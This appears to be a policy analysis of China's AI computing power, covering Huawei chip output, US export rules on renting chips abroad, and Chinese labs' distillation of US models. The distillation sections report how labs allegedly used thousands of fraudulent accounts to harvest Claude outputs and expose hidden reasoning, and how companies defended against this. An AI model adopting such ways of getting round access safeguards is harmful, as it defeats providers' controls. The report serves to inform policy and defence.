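Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, and each is far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, that comes to 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's chips will provide under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Other estimates are lower. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cited 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip worth about 3.4 H100s, so this is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. The figure for all US production was 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be about 1 to 2% of the US total.

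Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so the best ones sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make in quantity. The US has banned sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Epoch's best guess at Huawei's 2026 production shows how the company gets round the shortage:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
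| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, plus smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggled HBM were ten times China's own supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

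Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, so Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

Huawei does better on system size and memory speed per dollar. It can join up to 384 of its 910C chips into one system, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. On paper, Huawei's system is equivalent to about 290 H100s and Nvidia's GB200 rack to about 160, although Huawei's takes up 16 racks. At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT has as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. Generating a long answer depends heavily on memory speed because the system must reread the model's weights for each new token. Ascend chips are therefore closer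 to competitive for serving users than for training.

Software makes it even harder to train models on Chinese chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

### Three ways to get Nvidia chips

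Chinese companies can buy some Nvidia chips legally. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One of the conditions is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the US. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

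Beijing then told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying the H200, to protect its own chip industry; it allowed purchases only in July, to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (The Star, *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200*, 2026). This complicates both groups' arguments. China's government was already steering companies towards domestic chips when the US was willing to sell, so sales alone would probably not keep China dependent on Nvidia in the way Huang hopes. But it allowed the purchases because the labs needed better chips than Huawei could supply.

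*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that buying three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power at the time, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

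US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Megaspeed has bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In another case, smugglers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand.

Renting chips abroad is simpler, because they never enter China. A lab pays to use a foreign data centre, sends in its data and takes back the trained model. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. Most of the large sites that Epoch links to Chinese tenants are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

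ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, but about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented clusters tend to be larger. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Colossus 2. The Institute for Progress expected the rented total to grow from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would be more than 40% of the growth it forecast for China.

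### The rule of 16 November 2026

For years US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop such rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

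The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the US that gives companies based in China, or owned by Chinese parents, access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). That total covers all the chips these companies can use at one data centre or at several linked ones. The rule applies equally to Macau and to other countries under US arms embargoes.

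TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Then:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. According to calculations in The National Law Review (2026), 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300s would exceed it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let each customer receive more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

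Chip sellers must now collect the checks that their data-centre customers run on clients, including who owns those clients. If a data centre will not provide these checks, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, as The National Law Review explains. Data centres that already rent chips this way have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

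Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company and the exporter files monthly reports. Chip factories also have fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk, so Baidu may have trouble getting some of the chips it designs.

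The rule has several weak points:

- It doesn't cover data centres inside the US. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.
- It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. BIS will have to check what those chips actually do.
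- Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for new powers. The House passed a revised Remote Access Security Act to provide them, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts, but it has not become law.

BIS now says that chips bought mainly for a Chinese renter have needed a licence since 2023, and it asks companies that broke this rule to report themselves. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new limits firmly. China's Ministry of Commerce called them an abuse of export controls.

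### What 758 chips can train

The limit is far too low for a model like Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but not for every useful model. The rule from the first section gives the compute for pre-training. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, and Alibaba has not published its number of training tokens, so the calculation assumes 36 trillion, the figure for Qwen3-Max:

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

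An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Large training runs reach only part of that, and a reasonable assumption is 40%, or about 400 trillion. At that rate, the run would take about 26 months on 758 H100s. Finishing in 90 days would require about 6,600 chips, nearly nine times the limit.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s | H100s needed for 90 days |
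|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 14 billion | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3½ months | 900 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 26 months | 6,600 |
| A future 10-trillion-parameter Qwen | 300 billion | 6.5 × 10^25 | nearly 7 years | 21,000 |

The last row assumes the same number of training tokens as Qwen4-Max and the same active share, 3%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the times and chip counts, and more tokens would raise them in proportion.

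These figures cover one successful run, but reinforcement learning and experiments also need chips. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, all the runs together used more than four times as many chip-hours as the largest one. At that ratio, Alibaba would need over 26,000 H100s for 90 days to develop a model like Qwen3.8-Max. The comparison is loose because the study covered only reinforcement learning.

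The same arithmetic partly supports Huang's point. If Huawei's chips were as easy to use as Nvidia's, all of Horinger could pre-train Qwen3.8-Max in about a week. Huawei's chips are harder to use, and Horinger's buildings may not work as one cluster, but even at a quarter of that efficiency the run would take about a month. China therefore has enough chips for a few runs of today's size, but it is much shorter of chips when it has to run many experiments, train larger models and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time.

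The computing power used to train frontier models also keeps rising. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 older-generation GPUs and cites forecasts that a leading model could need millions of chips by 2030.

### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk estimated how much the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of frontier computing power. In its model, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the title of its analysis would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of that rented computing, and licences, exemptions and smuggling will all reduce the share it stops.

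A delay in getting computing power should cause a smaller delay in what Chinese models can do, because Chinese labs also learn from US models and published methods. The delay will also vary by company. In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad than other Chinese developers do.

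ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a document that the House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have roughly doubled China's rented and overseas computing power.

### Reported delays

Tencent has made the clearest statement. On its 18 November earnings call, it said the new limits had reduced the advanced computing power available to it, both rented and self-built, and the model after Hy4 might take longer, according to HK01 and ITHome. Martin Lau said Tencent could still build other kinds of capacity abroad itself but could no longer provide high-end GPUs there. He hoped to work with partners in other regions instead.

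Tencent had already lost some capacity early in November, when Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the company after US officials raised concerns. Tencent did not say how long the delay would last, and it has some reason to blame a rule that also affects its competitors when it explains a slow release to investors. Still, Hy4 came only four months after Hy3, so the timing of the next model will show fairly soon whether the pace has changed.

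Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule. One source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centres 90 days, so it can't explain the whole delay. Z.ai may have lost access early as suppliers became cautious, or the model may have been late for other reasons. US companies have also made it harder to train on their models' outputs, which affects post-training first.

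A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its computing power abroad. This forecast is for the worst case, since some data centres may get licences.

Labs were already short of computing power before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July and apologised in October for limiting use of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, because it moved chips from serving users to training. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Huang's description of empty data centres, unless those centres have chips that labs cannot easily use.

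The rule has also left data centres in Southeast Asia with spare capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. If US companies rent that capacity, the rule will increase their computing power as well as reduce China's.

### Moving to Chinese chips

Tencent expects the rule to make more Chinese companies rely on domestic suppliers and to make domestic supply grow faster. In early December, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can serve a strong model to many users, which frees Nvidia chips for training.

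Training a leading model on Chinese chips would be a much harder test. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. That many chips could comfortably do the computation required. The difficulty is keeping tens of thousands of them working together for weeks despite faults and immature software.

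Under pressure, engineers can improve software and learn to use Ascend chips fairly quickly. Producing more high-bandwidth memory or better chip-making machines takes longer, and both are under export controls. Huawei has brought forward one training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, but Epoch expects memory to limit Huawei's total output until about 2028, when the weakness of each chip becomes the bigger problem. Rui Ma expects the pressure to speed up China's chip industry, but said it would "take a while".

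The controls may therefore widen the US lead over the next two years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly expects the gap to grow in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to US restrictions later. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

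## Whether efficiency and distillation make up for fewer chips

A lab with fewer chips can keep up if it gets more out of each one. Chinese labs clearly do this to some extent, but people disagree about how. Their admirers credit good engineering. The US government and Anthropic attribute much of it to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A commentary on the policy site Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

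Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers what a lab can do with a tenth of its rivals' computing power. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. The ratio is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

### Why the gain has to be one-sided

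Suppose one lab has ten units of computing power and another has one. If both adopt a method that doubles what each chip achieves, they have the equivalent of twenty and two, so the gap is still tenfold. If a method triples what the second lab can do but doesn't help the first, the gap falls to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each route gives more help to the lab with less computing power.

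Inventing new methods mostly doesn't make up for having fewer chips, although a shortage does push researchers to be economical. DeepSeek developed a more compact way to store the information a model keeps about earlier text, and a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a problem against a group of other attempts. A lab with small training runs also loses less computing power when a risky design fails. But testing ideas takes chips, and AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs.

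Richer labs can pay more for talent too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, around twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Two of the richer labs, OpenAI and Google, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

Copying an existing AI system is quicker than inventing one. Epoch's example is RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute, but it scored 80.3 on the main accuracy measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 ×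 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its very rough guess for o1.

A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not eliminated most of the computing they need for research.

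Methods and researchers also move in both directions between Chinese and US labs. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so US labs can use them as easily as Tencent did for Hy4. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation is the most one-sided of the three routes, because the stronger lab has little to gain from the weaker lab's answers. In the strict sense, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. If the teacher gives one word 60%, another 30% and a third 10%, the student learns all three figures. An outsider using a chatbot sees only the word the model picked. Many people now also use "distillation" for training on this finished text, and most of the accusations against Chinese labs concern this looser kind.

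Companies routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Baidu also derived ERNIE 5.1 from a larger model of its own.

The clearest public measurements date from early 2025, when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

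| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, so only the smaller students save much computation. The 7-billion-parameter student has about a fifth of R1's active parameters and reached 95% of R1's MATH score, but only 69% of its GPQA score. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but on GPQA it scored less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods more easily than knowledge, which takes parameters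 to store.

Distillation takes little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, while Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3-Max on 9,000 times as many.

Epoch has less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch treats that as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because other improvements also helped. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini appears to be several times smaller than GPT-5, but human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

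Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The Institute for Progress expected a 16-fold advantage in computing power to produce a 13-month lead, and estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. If the lead in months grows with the logarithm of computing power, closing half of it is equivalent to a fourfold saving, which is consistent with Epoch's guess. Both estimates are rough, but even with a fourfold saving, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips would need 2.5 times as many to match it.

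### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. On 23 February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of gaining access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said it had identified the labs from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. In a memo to a House committee the same month, OpenAI accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek of similar conduct, as Mahmood describes in testimony to that committee.

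*Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen team had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and added more companies. The daily averages in the table are calculated from its totals.

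| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, as counted by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

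Anthropic also accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a service that resold access to US models. It said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers.

If both of Anthropic's counts for Alibaba are right, more than 120 million of the exchanges came after 5 June, at over three times the earlier daily rate. Either Alibaba stepped up the campaign around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

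Anthropic said that Alibaba used the material to help train Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, before the three months in the table, so the claim about Qwen3.5 must refer to earlier activity or to later updates to the model. According to Caixin Global (2026), the US government alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025.

That allegation comes from an advisory that the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, published on 8 September with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on data from US models and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their broadest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely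 a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies accused Tencent or Baidu. This does not prove that the two companies never trained on US models' outputs, since a company may escape notice or buy such data from a reseller.

### The replies

Little is documented about Alibaba's response. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on 25 June that the company had not answered a request for comment. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reported the next day that Alibaba had denied wrongdoing.

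China's government has answered more fully. According to PC Gamer, its embassy called a White House memo on distillation in April "pure slander". After the September advisory, Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the US of seeking a monopoly, as Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026) reports. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.)

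Distillation is common, but saying so does not answer the main complaint, which is that the labs used fake accounts to take outputs that Anthropic had refused to sell them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia raised a better objection on 24 July in a letter also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers not to restrict a standard technique in order to stop unlawful copying. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which is why US companies chose lobbying over lawsuits.

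Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions, and the company has an interest in making them because it competes with these labs and supports controls on chip exports. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because extracting a model's abilities at scale also requires advanced chips. This argument is weak for the copying itself, since Anthropic's chips generate the teacher's answers and training on those answers takes little computing. Epoch estimates that MiniMax collected up to 100 billion tokens, which is 0.3% of the 33.5 trillion that Baidu used to pre-train ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. Chips matter more for the pre-training before distillation and the reinforcement learning after it.

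### Lambert's argument

In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026), published after Z.ai launched that model, AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks distillation helps Chinese labs but is not the main reason they keep up. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to more post-training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index with about 750 billion parameters, against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Lambert argues that a lab cannot distil environments, the systems that run them at scale, or the methods for combining them in training.

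More generally, imitation does not replace reinforcement learning because a student that copies a teacher's answers learns mostly from the situations the teacher got into. On a long task, the student will sooner or later make a mistake the teacher would not have made, and it has few examples of how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own mistakes.

Lambert thinks the largest factor is probably how quickly the labs release their models. He estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese labs use the extra time to keep improving their scores. If so, the two sides' published models are closer together than their best internal ones. He also gives several smaller reasons:

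- Z.ai's engineers are very good and probably use computing power more efficiently than those at OpenAI or Anthropic.
- Its models have a narrower range of uses. GLM-5.3 probably does fewer things well than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, and the flagship GLM models do not handle images.
- Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks, because its scores affect its share price.
- American data companies have begun selling reinforcement learning environments to Chinese labs.

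Weeks later, Anthropic published claims that weaken part of this case. It said Z.ai had used Claude to write training tasks, supply solutions, build tests and judge answers. A simple environment is mostly a task with a test attached, so a US model can help a lab build environments even if nobody can copy environments from the model's answers. Anthropic also said that Z.ai had targeted US models' hacking skills before GLM-5.3 came out, and GLM-5.3 improved a great deal in that area.

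Z.ai would still have needed its own chips and software to run the environments, so Lambert's argument holds for the computing but less well for the content of the training.

### What US labs did in autumn 2026

Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, because it shows how the model solved the problem. Anthropic already summarised or encrypted this reasoning, but labs kept finding ways to expose it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, accounts created from 31 August can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation in ways that reveal this reasoning. For Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account.

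Anthropic also improved its automatic detection of suspicious requests and banned tens of thousands of accounts. On 12 October, it estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. Reuters specified in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also set up a joint arrangement against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which criticizes the US campaign.

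Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges held 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch used for MiniMax, the total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. This comparison overstates how useful the remaining tokens would be, because agent work covers far more skills than the mathematics and science in the R1 tests, and a lab needs fresh data each time a better teacher model comes out.

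Distillers can also switch to other models. When Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it, Z.ai reportedly switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

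The forecast in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall nine months behind rests partly on these measures. The article starts from an estimated lag of three to six months in September and assumes, without showing a calculation, that less distillation and fewer rented chips will lengthen it. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. If distillation closes half of a 13-month gap, losing about 40% of that benefit would lengthen the lag from six and a half months to nine.

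That would take time to appear, because the lag can grow by at most a month each month. It was six and a half months in mid-October, so it could not reach nine before the end of the year.

### Whether distillation is the main cause

Distillation does not seem to be the main reason for the small gap, because the labs that harvested more exchanges do not consistently have better models. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba had over six times as many exchanges a day as Moonshot and about eight times as many as Z.ai, but in August Qwen3.8-Max was slightly behind both companies' best models on the Artificial Analysis index. Tencent, which neither Anthropic nor the agencies accused, reported in November that Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on the same index.

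These comparisons are loose. Anthropic counted only the traffic to Claude that it detected, and a few well-chosen exchanges may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones. Tencent could also have benefited indirectly, because anyone can download the accused labs' open models and train on their outputs.

Chinese models should also be strongest in the skills that distillers targeted, which Anthropic lists as agent work, coding and reasoning. Kimi K3 fits this fairly well, since it is better at agent work than at very hard mathematics, but reinforcement learning would produce much the same pattern.

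A lab that relied on copying should rarely beat the models it copied, but Chinese models have beaten American ones on particular tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 at office work, and Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-Max beat Claude Fable 5 at following instructions. No Chinese model has led Epoch's overall index, though one would expect that whether the labs copy or simply have fewer chips.

The best test is how Chinese models perform once copying becomes harder, but other changes around the same time have so far made the result impossible to interpret. Kimi K3 had already fallen in the rankings by mid-September, before Anthropic announced its results, because US companies had released stronger models. Since then, Artificial Analysis has changed its scoring method and the US has restricted chip rentals abroad. The most direct sign yet that the defences against copying have had an effect is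 a report by The Information, cited by Tom's Hardware, that DeepSeek was having trouble with hidden reasoning.

On this evidence, distillation probably saves the labs that use it several months, but the agencies overstate its role when they call it the core of Chinese strategy. A lab still needs a strong base model to distil into and has to do its own reinforcement learning.

The next round of models should help to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing distillation data. A chip shortage would hold back everything, including pre-training and therefore breadth of knowledge. Losing distillation data would mainly hurt reasoning and agent work, and it should hurt Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek more than Tencent and Baidu, if those two really have done without it. Moonshot and Alibaba also depend more than other Chinese developers on data centres abroad, so comparing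 Z.ai and DeepSeek with Tencent and Baidu will give clearer evidence.

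## What public reports say about research priorities

Chip controls and distillation affect how quickly Chinese labs can advance. Observers disagree about the goals of those labs and of the Chinese state.

Many people think China is racing the United States to general intelligence by the same route, scaling. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, sees "a race, clearly, between China and the U.S.", and Eddie Wu's speech about superintelligence is the best support for this view from a Chinese company. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, which economists call diffusion. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Georgetown research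 centre CSET, takes a third view, that the state deliberately funds both language models and their alternatives.

Wu speaks for one company, Luong writes mostly about government policy, and Hannas and colleagues studied scientists at public institutes, so each reading could be right about its own subject but wrong about China as a whole.

### The case for diffusion

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" initiative in August 2025. According to Luong, it organised Chinese AI policy around widespread adoption and set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. The idea goes back at least to a 2017 national plan, which encouraged the use of AI in factories, hospitals, transport and the armed forces.

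The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls on China to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence". It mentions agents, models that handle several kinds of data, and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. It also asks for "high-value scenarios" where developers can use and improve models. The text fits a strategy of spreading AI through the economy well, but the plural "pathways" also fits a strategy of pursuing several research approaches, and nothing in the text excludes scaling.

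Governments support the policy by subsidising the cost of using models, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. But Luong notes that data centres in those regions were only 20 to 30% utilised in 2025. This agrees with Jensen Huang's description of idle data centres and suggests that subsidies increase capacity more easily than demand.

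Luong thinks China gains from two feedback loops. In the digital loop, one lab publishes an open-weight model, others adapt it, and the next lab starts from the improved version. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face. ByteDance, for example, adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe videos, and the result was the site's most downloaded large-scale model late that year.

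The physical loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. A company takes a small open model, trains it further for one job and runs it on site. The work produces data that isn't available on the internet, which the company uses to improve the model. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so Luong concludes that US export controls restrict the digital loop but largely not the physical one.

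Luong's evidence is much stronger for the digital loop. The main example for the physical loop is a factory in Guangdong province, where AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut repair rates by 20% and saved over a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. That saving is useful, but it doesn't show that factory data has improved anyone's next model.

The two loops also conflict, because the digital loop relies on labs sharing their models, while the physical loop produces data that each company has good reason to keep to itself. Since 2023 Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which probably gives them more reason to keep it. In April 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The government is trying to fix this with a national registration platform and large public datasets.

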